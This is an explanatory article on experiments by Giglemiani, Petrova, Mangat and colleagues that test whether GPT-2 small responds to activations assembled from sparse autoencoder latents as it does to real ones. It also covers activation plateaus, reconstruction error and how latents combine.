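# What Chatrik Singh Mangat's SAE experiments imply about what sparse autoencoder features capture

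## Sparse autoencoders and the perturbation test

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that represents the internal state of a larger one as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of thousands. Researchers who study language models use SAEs in the hope that these features are the units the model computes with. Giglemiani, Petrova, Mangat and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, tested this on OpenAI's GPT-2. They built artificial internal states from SAE features and checked whether the model responded to them as it does to its own. Freely assembled combinations failed the test. Combinations that imitated some of the statistics and geometry of real states came closer, and the SAE's reconstructions of real states, which are also built from a few features, very nearly passed.

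Giorgi Giglemiani, Nora Petrova and Chatrik Singh Mangat wrote the paper as equal first authors, with Jett Janiak and Stefan Heimersheim as co-authors. They did the work at LASR Labs, a London AI safety research programme, where Heimersheim, of Apollo Research, supervised the team.

### From activations to latents

GPT-2 is a transformer, a stack of layers that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs probabilities for the next token. At each token position, the model carries a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds its result to. These experiments use GPT-2 small, in which the vector has 768 numbers and passes through 12 layers. Below, "activation" means the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token position.

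The 768 numbers are hard to interpret one at a time, and the usual explanation is superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define it as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a unit that the model itself represents or computes with, such as "this text is in French". Each feature has its own direction in the space of activations. A 768-dimensional space has at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, so the directions of any further features must overlap with others.

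Overlap has a price. Suppose two features have directions d₁ and d₂, each of length one, and strengths a₁ and a₂. The activation is then a₁d₁ + a₂d₂, and a later layer that reads along d₁ gets

a₁ + a₂(d₁·d₂)

instead of a₁. The second term is interference. If features are rarely active, most such terms are zero most of the time, and the model can afford the arrangement.

An SAE is an attempt to undo the packing. Its encoder multiplies the activation x by a learned matrix, adds a learned offset and, in the basic design, sets every negative result to zero. That yields one number for each dictionary entry. The entries are called latents, and the numbers are their strengths, nearly all of them zero on any given input. The decoder then multiplies each latent's direction by its strength and adds everything up, along with a constant vector. In symbols,

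x = b + Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ + e

where b is the constant (the bias), zᵢ is the strength of latent i, dᵢ is its direction, and e is whatever the SAE fails to capture, the reconstruction error. Everything on the right except e is the reconstruction, x̂. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard training objective, which is to make the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

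as small as possible. The first term is the squared error. The second charges for latent strength, which pushes most strengths to zero, and λ fixes how much accuracy the SAE gives up for sparsity.

The LASR Labs team used SAEs that Bloom (2024) had released in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, one for each layer. Each SAE has about 25,000 latents (32 for every dimension of the residual stream) and was trained on 300 million tokens of web text. The team worked at layer 1, where the SAE explains 98.37% of the variance in activations with an average of fewer than 15 active latents per token, although about a sixth of its latents never activate. When Bloom replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, GPT-2's prediction loss rose from about 3.3 to 3.33.

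### Why a good reconstruction is not enough

These numbers are good, but they don't establish that the SAE has found GPT-2's features, because the training objective doesn't depend on what later layers do with x. Any set of directions that compresses activations well will score well, including directions that matter only because some word or topic is common in the text.

The prediction loss is harder to dismiss because it depends on the later layers, but it only tests the sum of the SAE's feature vectors, not each vector in the sum. The same total can be written as a sum of vectors in infinitely many ways, and a model that receives roughly the right total will make roughly the right prediction whichever vectors the SAE used.

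Korznikov and colleagues show that an SAE can explain most of the variance in a dataset while recovering few of the directions that generated it. They built artificial data from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them the most frequent ones. The fourth, which allows a fixed number of active latents per input, recovered 43%, and 99.9% in an easier setting where all features were equally common. SAEs can therefore find the true directions, but the reconstruction score does not measure whether they have.

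Readability is also a weak guide. Researchers usually score it by having a language model describe a latent in words, then checking how well the description predicts where the latent is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings the latents scored about as well as those from properly trained models. A transformer with random weights has learned nothing, so a readable latent is not by itself evidence of learned computation. However, the latents from the randomised models tended to respond to one token or a handful, and they did not become more abstract in later layers. SAEs evidently pick up something extra from trained models that the standard scores do not capture.

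Shi and colleagues say that claiming a feature explains the network's computation requires intervening on the feature and measuring what changes.

### Heimersheim and Mendel's test

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) proposed an intervention of this kind. Heimersheim, who ran the experiments, worried that an SAE might find a feature because a concept is common in the dataset rather than because the model uses it, and wanted a check that did not depend on the dataset.

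The perturbation test is based on a theoretical argument that *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) traces to work by Kaarel Hänni and colleagues. If a model computes with features in superposition, interference introduces small errors into each layer's inputs, and these errors will grow from layer to layer unless something removes them. The network therefore has to suppress interference while preserving the signal, so it should react less to a perturbation along an arbitrary direction than to one along a feature.

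To look for such behaviour, Heimersheim ran GPT-2 small on ten-token snippets of web text and took the last token's activation early in the model (layer 1, counting from zero). Heimersheim then shifted that activation in some direction, first slightly and then by larger and larger amounts, and ran the remaining layers after each shift. To compare each result with the undisturbed run, Heimersheim measured the distance between the two final-layer activations and the KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the two sets of next-token predictions. For scale, two unrelated activations are typically about 50 units apart.

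For comparison with real activations, Heimersheim drew random ones from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance. Matching the covariance matters because GPT-2 is much less sensitive to directions chosen without regard to how activations vary, so a control that ignored it would have exaggerated how special real activations are.

The first finding is that a perturbation's effect depends on where it starts. When Heimersheim rotated a real activation in a random direction, keeping its length fixed, the output barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. When the starting point was a random activation, the output began to change immediately. The region around a real activation where the output barely changes is called an activation plateau, and the sudden increase in change at its edge is called a blowup. On the error-correction account, a real activation has perhaps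 a hundred active features out of some 20,000, and a random shift adds a small amount of many others, each too weak to pass whatever threshold the later layers apply.

The second finding is that shifting a real activation towards another real activation produced a blowup sooner than shifting it towards a random one. The same explanation applies, since the difference between two real activations should involve only a couple of hundred features, and a shift concentrated on so few will cross the threshold earlier.

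This second result now looks weaker. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, pointed out that both kinds of shift run from the original activation to a target, so both partly subtract the original, which itself has a large effect. They tested directions without that component by taking the difference between two other activations, either real or random. At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, the gap between real and random almost vanished. Heimersheim has since added a note to the original post expressing less confidence in the result. The plateau finding is more secure, because it compares starting points and most of the curves in the later paper still begin with a plateau. But the caveat also applies to the LASR Labs experiments, which measured sensitivity along directions from the original activation to a target.

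### Where plateaus come from

Researchers dispute what plateaus prove about superposition, but they are clearly a product of training. The evidence comes from a companion paper that Mangat co-wrote at LASR Labs. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took the activations A and B that two prompts produce after the first layer and moved between them along the line

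A + α(B − A)

with α going from 0 to 1 in small steps. At each step they put the blended vector into the run on the first prompt and measured how far the final-layer activation had moved. A model that responded in proportion would give a straight line.

In the small model Qwen2-0.5B, the line for the prompts "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in" was flat, jumped, then was flat again. The line was nearly straight for two prompts that differed only in whether a cloud was of "mist" or "dust". The researchers interpret this to mean that the first pair sits in two separate stable regions (their term for plateaus) and the second pair shares one. The contrast between similar and dissimilar prompts was smaller in larger Qwen2 models.

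They then ran 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts from English books through OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Before training, the typical curve was close to a straight line. It grew steeper during training and was steeper in larger models. A steeper typical curve could mean sharper borders or more regions, and two-dimensional slices through OLMo-7B's activations suggest some of both. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma, although Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later measured plateaus in Gemma-2-9B.

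Readability scores for SAE features can stay high even when a model's weights are replaced with random numbers. Stable regions are a more promising test of whether an artificial activation resembles a real one, because they are absent at initialisation and emerge only as the model learns.

In 2025 Matthew Shinkle and Heimersheim narrowed down the mechanism in GPT-2 Large. They blended the activations of two texts that differed only in the last token and recorded the result at every later layer. Each layer flattened the plateaus a little more and sharpened the boundary between them, with earlier layers contributing somewhat more.

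A transformer layer has two parts: attention, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. Shinkle and Heimersheim froze the output of one part at a time, holding it at its average over all the blends. Freezing attention hardly changed the curves, but freezing the MLPs removed the plateaus. The plateaus were almost the same in a version of the model without layer normalisation, the step that rescales activations before each part, so they don't depend on rescaling. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, also attribute the effect mainly to the MLPs, based on their own observations in newer models.

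### The prediction for SAE latents

Gradual flattening by the MLPs is what we would expect if later layers correct small errors, but it does not show what they are correcting. Heimersheim and Mendel suggested using SAEs to investigate this. If latents are features in the theory's sense, then adding some latents to a real activation and removing others should produce an activation that also sits on a plateau. They also guessed that a shift along a single latent's direction would leave the plateau sooner than a shift spread over several latents' directions.

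The first prediction assumes that later layers compare each feature separately with a threshold. If so, an activation's effect depends only on which features are on and how strongly, and any sparse selection should do as well as any other. Giglemiani and colleagues call this the "bag of SAE latents" hypothesis. It is a strong claim, because the active latents in real text are not a random draw from the dictionary, and some of the ways they occur together might affect GPT-2's computation.

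## How activations were built from latents, and how GPT-2 responded

To test the bag hypothesis, Giglemiani and colleagues built synthetic activations from latents in three ways and ran two tests on them. In one, they moved a real activation towards each kind of synthetic activation and recorded how soon the later layers reacted. In the other, they started from a synthetic activation and checked whether it sat on a plateau.

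The setup is Heimersheim and Mendel's: GPT-2 small, 10-token prompts, and a change to the last token's activation at the input to layer 1. Call the original activation the base, A, and the activation they moved towards the target, T. At step n, with n running from 0 to 100, they replaced A with

A + 0.5·n·D

where D is the unit vector pointing from A to T. Each step covers 0.5 units, so a full run covers 50, slightly less than the typical length of an activation (about 56). Real targets lay about 40 units from the base on average, which means that a typical run passed its target at around step 80.

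Heimersheim's two measures of the effect are final-layer distance and KL divergence. The team relied mainly on distance because KL divergence gives a step-shaped curve even for shifts made just before GPT-2 converts its last activation into predictions. No layers remain to correct those shifts, so a plateau in KL might come from the measure itself.

Each run produces a curve, and the team located its blowup at the maximum-slope step, where the final-layer distance rises fastest. An early maximum-slope step means GPT-2 is sensitive to that direction. The team made 1,000 runs for each type of target and compared these steps with those for real targets using the KS statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. A KS of 0.45 means that at some step, the share of runs past their blowup differs by 45 percentage points between the two types. With 1,000 runs of each type, chance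 alone would rarely give a KS above about 0.06.

### The three recipes

All three recipes start by encoding the base activation with the SAE, which gives a list of active latents and their strengths. Each recipe then keeps the strengths but changes which latents have them. Real activations that the SAE reconstructs well had about 21 active latents on average. The strongest latent accounted for about 49% of the total strength and the second strongest for about 10%, so the choice of the strongest latent matters far more than any other.

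For synthetic-random activations, the team gave the strengths to latents picked at random from the dictionary.

In synthetic-baseline activations, each active latent is replaced with one of the 10 latents closest to it in how often they are active in ordinary text, and the replacement is given the old latent's strength. This is the paper's main version of the bag of latents. It roughly preserves how often latents are active, but ignores any relation between them.

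Synthetic-structured activations add some geometry. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. In real activations, the weaker latents tend to lean slightly towards the strongest one, with an average similarity of 0.18, although many are close to perpendicular to it. The team imitated this in four steps:

1. Take the base's strongest latent and list the 100 working latents whose frequency is closest to its own.
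2. From that list, choose the latent whose cosine similarity to the base's strongest latent is nearest to 0.42. This becomes the strongest latent of the synthetic activation, with the same strength as the one it replaces.
3. For each remaining latent in the base, compute its similarity to the base's strongest latent. Find a latent with that same similarity to the new strongest latent, and give it the old latent's strength.
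4. Set every other latent to zero and decode.

The figure of 0.42 is the average cosine similarity between two real activations, measured from the SAE's bias.

The name "structured" is generous, because the recipe matches frequency for the strongest latent only. Of the 210 pairs in a set of 21 latents, it controls the 20 that include the strongest latent. The team found that even with these controls, the similarities in the finished activations did not closely match those in real ones.

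The recipe also mixes two kinds of similarity. Step 3 copies the relations among latents within one activation, which don't matter according to the bag hypothesis. Step 2 sets where the synthetic activation lies relative to the base, and this accounts for most of the main result.

### Moving towards each kind of target

Blowups came earliest with real targets, where the slope peaked at step 41.11 on average, after a shift of about 20 units, or roughly half the distance to the target. With random targets, the mean was step 52.49, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic against real targets was 0.45. Random targets were about as far from the base as real ones, so distance can't explain the delay.

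Synthetic-baseline targets fell in between, at step 49.61 with a KS of 0.28. Synthetic-structured targets came close to real ones, at step 43.48 with a KS of 0.11. They were still distinguishable, partly because the timing of their blowups varied more, with a standard deviation of 12.79 steps compared with 10.40 for real targets.

Giglemiani and colleagues concluded that latents carry more information about the model's computation than random directions do, because GPT-2 reacts sooner to synthetic-baseline targets than to random ones. They also concluded that the relations between latents matter, because GPT-2 reacts even sooner to synthetic-structured targets.

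Structured targets still ranked above baseline ones when the team measured the curves in other ways. With KL divergence in place of final-layer distance, the KS was 0.13 for structured targets and 0.32 for baseline ones. A measure based on the area under the curve gave 0.09 and 0.25.

The ranking of baseline above random is less stable. The team also recorded the first step at which each curve's slope differs from its initial slope by more than 10%. On that measure, baseline targets were less like real ones (KS 0.40) than random points were (0.22). The team suggests that curves towards baseline targets start out steeper, so their slopes have to change by a larger amount to cross the 10% threshold. That is plausible, but it also means that baseline targets disturb the final layer differently from real ones from the start.

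### How much of the result is distance?

The targets were not all equally far from the base, and a nearer target can bring the blowup forward. To see why, write the base as in the earlier decomposition, b + Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ + e, and the synthetic target as b + Σᵢ zᵢd′ᵢ, where the d′ᵢ are the directions of the replacement latents. A fraction t of the way from base to target, the activation is

b + (1 − t)(Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ + e) + t Σᵢ zᵢd′ᵢ

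Halfway to the target, every original latent and every replacement is at half strength. If the blowup happens near the point where the two sets balance, it will happen after a shorter shift when the target is closer.

The synthetic-structured recipe puts its targets closer to the base activation. Two activations that each lie a distance r from the bias, with cosine similarity c, are r√(2 − 2c) apart, which is 1.08r at a similarity of 0.42 and 1.41r at zero. The team chose a strongest latent with a cosine similarity of 0.42 to the base's strongest latent and gave it about half the total strength, which pulled the whole synthetic activation towards the base.

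They therefore repeated the test with relative steps, dividing each path from base to target into 100 equal parts, whatever its length. Most blowups towards real targets came between steps 30 and 70. The team interprets this to mean that later layers handle a mixture with less than 30% of the target as the base plus some noise, and a mixture with more than 70% as the target plus some noise.

The table shows results for both versions of the test, taken from the appendix by Giglemiani and colleagues. The fixed-step figures there differ slightly from the main results. The last column is a rough estimate of the average distance to the target, calculated as the mean shift at the blowup divided by the mean fraction of the path covered.

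| Target | Fixed steps: mean | KS | Relative steps: mean | KS | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 41.21 | 0.00 | 51.65 | 0.00 | 40 |
| Random | 52.49 | 0.44 | 64.89 | 0.62 | 40 |
| Synthetic-random | 51.30 | 0.39 | 55.25 | 0.19 | 46 |
| Synthetic-baseline | 49.88 | 0.31 | 57.07 | 0.27 | 44 |
| Synthetic-structured | 43.45 | 0.11 | 55.69 | 0.22 | 39 |
| Structured, without the 0.42 rule | 50.17 | 0.31 | 54.47 | 0.17 | 46 |

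With relative steps, most of the structured recipe's lead over the baseline disappears. Its KS is 0.22 and the baseline's is 0.27, compared with 0.11 and 0.31 with fixed steps. The team acknowledges this and attributes it to distance.

The bottom row is more damaging. For these targets, the team chose the strongest latent by frequency alone, without requiring it to resemble the base's strongest latent, but kept the similarities inside the synthetic activation. On fixed steps, the KS rose from 0.11 to 0.31, the same as the baseline. So the structured recipe's advantage in the main test came from placing the target near the base. The relations among the target's own latents, which the experiment was meant to test, made no visible difference there.

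The appendix's table also contradicts its text. According to the text, frequency matters in the relative-step test, and both the baseline and structured recipes outperform synthetic-random. In the table, synthetic-random targets are closer to real ones than baseline or structured targets are, on both the mean and the KS statistic. Their spread is also closer, with a standard deviation of 8.74 steps, against 7.42 for real targets and about 11.3 for the other two. The table therefore doesn't support the claim that matching frequency helps. It isn't safe to conclude that random choice is better either, because the baseline's fixed-step KS moved by 0.03 between the main results and the appendix, as much as the gap between synthetic-random and structured here.

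Relative steps are also biased, because they favour distant targets. If GPT-2 reacted after the same length of shift in every direction, a more distant target would cause a blowup at a smaller fraction of the path. This is roughly what happened with synthetic-random targets. In fixed steps, they caused blowups barely sooner than random points did (51.30 against 52.49), and their much better result in relative steps is mostly due to their greater distance.

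Two findings are the safest to rely on because they hold whether we count the length of the shift or the fraction of the path. Real targets cause earlier blowups than any synthetic type, and synthetic-baseline targets cause earlier blowups than random points, despite lying further away. GPT-2 therefore responds differently to real activations and to assembled ones, which is evidence against the bag hypothesis. The test does not show that cosine similarity is the missing property.

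### Starting from a synthetic activation

The plateau test avoids much of this trouble because its measurement doesn't depend on the distance between a synthetic activation and the base it came from. The team moved real, random, synthetic-baseline and synthetic-structured activations each towards a random activation, again with 1,000 runs for each type. They recorded the first step at which the final-layer distance from the starting run passed 20. A later crossing means a flatter plateau.

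Real activations had clearly the flattest surroundings. Synthetic-structured activations looked much like random points drawn from a normal distribution. Synthetic-baseline activations, built from latents with realistic strengths and frequencies, had the steepest rise of all, so they were more fragile than the random points.

The gap between structured and baseline activations is the paper's better evidence that relations among latents matter, since nearness to the base can't produce it in the same way. But an activation can cross the threshold early because its plateau is either short or tilted, and the crossing step doesn't distinguish the two. Even around real activations, the final-layer distance rises linearly before the blowup, with a slope that varies from run to run.

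For these recipes, the prediction that plateaus would surround shuffled latents failed. Heimersheim and Mendel's original prediction was milder. It concerned real activations with "a couple of SAE features" added or removed, whereas the LASR Labs team replaced all 21 or so latents at once. A plateau might well remain after two latents change but not after all of them do. Still, if later layers only compared each latent with its own threshold, the plateau should have remained even when the whole set was replaced.

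One likely problem is that the recipes combine latents that never occur together. Bloom's examples from layer 2 include a latent for "c" as a fragment of a split word and another for "President". No token is both, but a recipe based on frequency can still activate both latents at once. Giglemiani and colleagues left co-occurrence to future work. They did find that the SAE's reconstructions of real activations have plateaus, so building an activation from latents does not in itself remove the plateaus.

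### Limits of the experiments

The team tested one layer of one small model, with one set of SAEs, and changed only the last token of very short prompts. Starting at layer 1 probably helped them see plateaus at all, because plateaus build up from layer to layer, as Shinkle and Heimersheim found in *Activation plateaus* (2025), and going from layer 1 to the end of layer 11 covers almost all of GPT-2 small. The differences between real and synthetic activations might be harder to detect from a later starting layer. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim have since run perturbation tests on six larger models, but they took their directions from contrasts between kinds of text, so we can't infer from their results how these recipes would work in other models.

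The maximum-slope step is a crude summary. It assumes a smooth curve with one clear jump, and many individual curves are not like that.

The recipes take their strengths, and in the structured case their similarities, from the base activation that the run starts from. This could make a synthetic target resemble the base in ways that an unrelated real target would not. The team repeated the construction with information from a different real activation and the results did not change, which largely answers this concern.

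Another flaw, which Lee and Heimersheim identified at layer 6, is that moving towards a target subtracts the base. It may matter less here, because removing the base from the direction made very little difference when Lee and Heimersheim made the comparison at layer 2 and measured final-layer distance, as the LASR Labs team did.

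## Does the missing structure lie in the error or in how latents combine?

A synthetic activation is a pure sum of latents, so it lacks the reconstruction error present in a real activation. It also combines latents that ordinary text might never activate together. Either difference could explain why GPT-2 responds differently to synthetic and real activations.

Giglemiani and colleagues ran a control experiment to separate these explanations. They encoded and decoded each real target with the SAE, then moved the base activation towards the reconstruction instead of the target itself. A reconstruction also lacks the error, but its latents and their strengths come from real text.

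GPT-2 responded to the reconstructions almost exactly as it did to the originals. With fixed steps, the mean blowup came at step 41.49 for reconstructions and 41.11 for real targets, and the KS statistic was 0.02, no more than expected by chance. With relative steps, the means were 53.34 and 51.60, and the KS statistic was 0.11. The plateaus around reconstructions fit this result, though the team doesn't report their size.

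The two versions of the test probably differ because the reconstructions are slightly closer to the base than the originals are, at about 39 units rather than about 40 by the same estimate as before. SAEs trained with a penalty on latent strength tend to make their latents slightly too weak, which would shorten the reconstruction and bring it closer to the base. So the relative steps are the better guide to the error's effect, which is a delay of about 2% of the path.

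This control is evidence that sparse combinations of latents can behave like real activations, because a reconstruction is a sparse combination of latents. The combinations that failed to do so were assembled without the pattern found in real text.

However, a reconstruction is also very close to a real activation. Real activations are about 40 units apart, which implies a total variance of roughly 800 (half of 40 squared). The SAE leaves 1.63% of that variance unexplained, or about 13, so a typical error is about 3.6 units long, whereas blowups came after about 20 units. A reconstruction is therefore probably on the plateau of the activation it came from, and any other point that close might do equally well, whatever dictionary produced it. The control makes the error an unlikely cause of the synthetic activations' failure, but it does not show that GPT-2 computes with the latents.

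### How much the errors disturb predictions

Earlier evidence had suggested that SAE errors change a model's predictions more than their size implies. In 2024 Wes Gurnee tested Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs on 2 million tokens of text. Gurnee replaced activations with their SAE reconstructions, then with random points the same distance from the originals, and measured the KL divergence between the old and new predictions in each case. The reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points, depending on the layer. The gap remained when Gurnee changed only one token's activation, and weak latents did not explain it. Gurnee called the errors pathological because training had made them small but left them pointing in directions that affect the model's predictions.

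Lee and Heimersheim suspected the comparison, because Gurnee's random points ignored how activations normally vary. For a new baseline, they drew two random activations, r₁ and r₂, with realistic covariance, and moved the original activation x to

x + ε(r₁ − r₂)/‖r₁ − r₂‖

where ε is the length of the SAE's error. The difference r₁ − r₂ varies most along the directions in which real activations vary most, and it avoids the subtraction of x that had skewed the earlier sensitivity tests.

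Lee and Heimersheim reproduced Gurnee's result with the old baseline, but most of the excess change in predictions disappeared with the new one. At layer 6, reconstructions from SAEs of several sparsity levels changed the predictions about as much as the new baseline did. At other layers, reconstructions sometimes changed the predictions more than the baseline and sometimes less, and Lee and Heimersheim could not explain why.

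Gurnee's measurement still holds, but it no longer seems to indicate anything abnormal. Although an SAE error may still be harmful, it disturbs GPT-2 about as much as we should expect from a shift of the same length along directions in which activations normally vary.

An error's length is a poor guide to its effect. Lee and Heimersheim also studied end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's predictions rather than the activation. These SAEs leave long errors that barely affect the predictions. When Lee and Heimersheim extended the errors, the predictions stayed fairly stable up to a shift of about 50 units and then changed sharply.

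None of this conflicts with the reconstruction control, because the two kinds of test measure different things. Gurnee, Lee and Heimersheim measured the small change in output when a reconstruction replaces the activation it came from, and in their main tests they replaced the activations at every token position. The LASR Labs team moved one token's activation towards a reconstruction from a different prompt and recorded where the blowup occurred. An error of 3 or 4 units can hardly move a blowup that occurs after 20, but it can still change the output because plateaus are not perfectly flat.

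### Dark matter

Researchers use "dark matter" to refer to the part of activations that SAEs leave unexplained. The term covers several quantities, and Shi and colleagues warn against comparing them. They include the share of variance that a reconstruction misses and the share of a model's traced computation that passes through the error terms.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error vector e in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a matrix B on 150,000 activations so that Bx best predicted e, then tested it on 97,000 others. About half of the error vector was predictable, ranging from 15% to 72% across SAEs, whereas no such matrix would work if the errors were random noise. A similar linear fit usually predicted more than 90% of the variation in the error's squared length, with a range of 70% to 95%.

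Engels and colleagues interpret the predictable part of the error, Bx, as coming largely from features that the SAE has not learned yet. A larger dictionary should reduce it, and in the middle layers it did. The remainder, e − Bx, which they call nonlinear error, stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew, as long as the number of active latents was fixed. They suspect that it isn't made of missing features. New SAEs trained on each part differed modestly. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents were slightly harder to interpret. Both parts raised the model's prediction loss roughly in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear part is not just harmless noise.

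Better encoding does not remove the nonlinear error either. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary fixed and used a slower, more exact method to choose the latents. This cut the total error by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports a similar pattern for SAEs trained only on clinical text. These SAEs had smaller errors than general-purpose SAEs, and a larger share of their error was nonlinear.

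The lack of dark matter probably doesn't explain why synthetic activations behave differently from real ones. The reconstructions used as a control also lack dark matter, but they behave like real activations.

The LASR Labs experiments can't show what the dark matter contains or whether GPT-2 needs it. The SAE leaves little unexplained at layer 1, so removing the error changes the activations only slightly. The percentages from Engels and colleagues also may not apply at layer 1. In the first few layers of the models they studied, the error's length was much harder to predict from the activation, and the current token was a better predictor.

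The amount left unexplained may also be larger than it looks. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that a single direction accounts for 97% of the variance in GPT-2's middle layer, so an SAE can score well by getting that direction right. Theirs explained 99.6% of the total variance but left about 14% of the variance in all other directions unexplained. They did not test layer 1. If the same problem exists there, the estimate of 3.6 units is less reliable, but the blowup results are unaffected because they come from measuring GPT-2's response directly.

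### Which latents occur together

If the error isn't responsible, the difference must come from which latents the recipes combine and how strongly. There is plenty of room to go wrong. The SAE has 24,576 latents, and a well-reconstructed activation has about 21 active ones, so the number of possible sets is

24,576! / (21! × 24,555!) ≈ 3 × 10⁷²

Even if each of the 300 million tokens in the SAE's training text had activated a different set of latents, the text would have covered only about one in 10⁶⁴ possible sets. The synthetic-baseline recipe picks from 10 candidates for each latent, so it allows up to 10²¹ combinations for a single base activation.

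These numbers are consistent with the bag hypothesis, because any finite amount of text would cover only a tiny share of the sets even if every latent were active independently of the others. The hypothesis would be in doubt only if some combinations were more common in text than others and the model depended on the difference.

Some combinations of latents are clearly more common in text than chance would predict. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom counted how often pairs of latents were active on the same token in GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2b. If latents i and j were independent, both would be active on a fraction p(i) × p(j) of tokens, where p(i) and p(j) are the fractions on which each is active. Many pairs occurred together far less often than that, and some far more often.

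The pairs that tend to activate together form clusters, and in some of these, what a latent indicates depends on which others are active with it. Clarke and colleagues found a cluster of eight latents for the days of the week at layer 0 of GPT-2 small. Seven of them each respond to one day. The eighth looks like a second latent for Tuesday when examined alone, but in combination with any of the other seven it indicates that the day's name has no space before it. GPT-2 treats "Friday" with and without a leading space as different tokens. A recipe that replaces each latent separately would break up such a pair.

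The relative strength of latents can also carry meaning. In Gemma-2-2b, one cluster responds to the word "of" in expressions of quantity, with separate latents for "some of" and "all of". When the "some of" latent is stronger, the phrase tends to be something like "many of". When the "all of" latent is stronger, it tends to be "almost all of". The LASR Labs recipes reassign the strengths, so the copy may lose the meaning carried by the original ratios.

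Clarke and colleagues also give reasons for caution. Most latents in their clusters could still be interpreted individually, and co-occurrence weakened as dictionaries grew. Their GPT-2 dictionaries ranged from 768 to 49,152 latents, so the LASR Labs SAE is towards the wide end, where co-occurrence is weaker. Co-occurrence may also only reflect which words and topics go together in text, and it doesn't show that later layers use the combination.

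Experiments that intervene on several latents at once are more direct. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compares two ways of predicting the effect of steering a model with a group of latents. One adds up the latents' individual effects, and the other also includes the effect of each pair. On questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, including pairs reduced the estimated unexplained fraction from 0.64 to 0.39. In a separate comparison of six SAEs for Gemma-3 1B, reconstruction quality was a poor guide to how predictable the joint effects were. The model's response therefore depends on how latents combine. This would be true even if every latent were a genuine feature, because a nonlinear network can compute things such as "A and B, but not C".

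Some latents have to be active together for their sum to be correct. Delisle and Tan found this in TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents active. Several latents together represented the one dominant direction, and their components in other directions cancelled out. Removing one latent broke the cancellation and did a lot of damage, so a latent can look important when it may only be cancelling unwanted components of the others. But SAEs trained with a penalty on latent strength, like the one the LASR Labs team used, did not show the same pattern, so this may not explain the synthetic activations.

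The strongest latents dominate the effect on the model as well as the sum. EleutherAI, a research group, found this by rebuilding activations in Gemma 2 9B from subsets of their active latents. The strongest 20% were enough to bring the disturbance to the same order of magnitude as with the full SAE. When a subset left out some of the strongest latents, predictions could collapse even if it included more than half of the active ones. The synthetic-baseline recipe always replaces the strongest latent and does not ensure that the new one fits with the rest.

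Context also changes which latents are active. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, gave models phrases such as "shovel" and "yellow shovel" and compared the latents active on the noun. Adding an adjective typically switched off 20–60% of the noun's original latents, and adding more adjectives switched off more. If latents were a simple list of properties, the adjective would only have added to them. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer, so the model had previously represented at least some of the missing information. SAEs trained on simple artificial data did behave like lists. Bolik and colleagues can't tell whether the instability in real models comes from the SAE or from the model itself, but either way the active latents don't combine as independent parts.

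### How similarity changes the sum

Relations among latents also affect an activation's length. The squared length of a sum of latents is

‖Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ‖² = Σᵢ zᵢ² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ zᵢzⱼ(dᵢ·dⱼ)

The last term is zero if the directions are perpendicular. In real activations it is positive, because the active latents have an average cosine similarity of 0.29 with each other and 0.18 with the strongest one. If the top latent has 49% of the total strength, the second has 10%, and the other 19 share the rest equally, the real combination's length is about 0.65 times the total strength. Perpendicular latents with the same strengths would give a length of 0.51 times the total, about a fifth shorter.

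A shuffled activation is therefore weaker overall, even though every latent has a realistic strength. The same calculation puts it about 47 units from the base, close to the 46 estimated earlier for synthetic-random targets. This weakness may explain some of the difference between shuffled and real activations, without later layers having to recognise particular combinations of latents. But length can't fully explain the missing plateaus, because random activations have realistic variance and also lack them.

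### Curved structures

Latents could also depend on each other because the model represents some things as curves rather than as separate directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found such curves in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. Days of the week lie around a loop, and temperatures and years lie along other curved shapes. Moving activations along these shapes changed the model's answers smoothly, which suggests that the model uses them.

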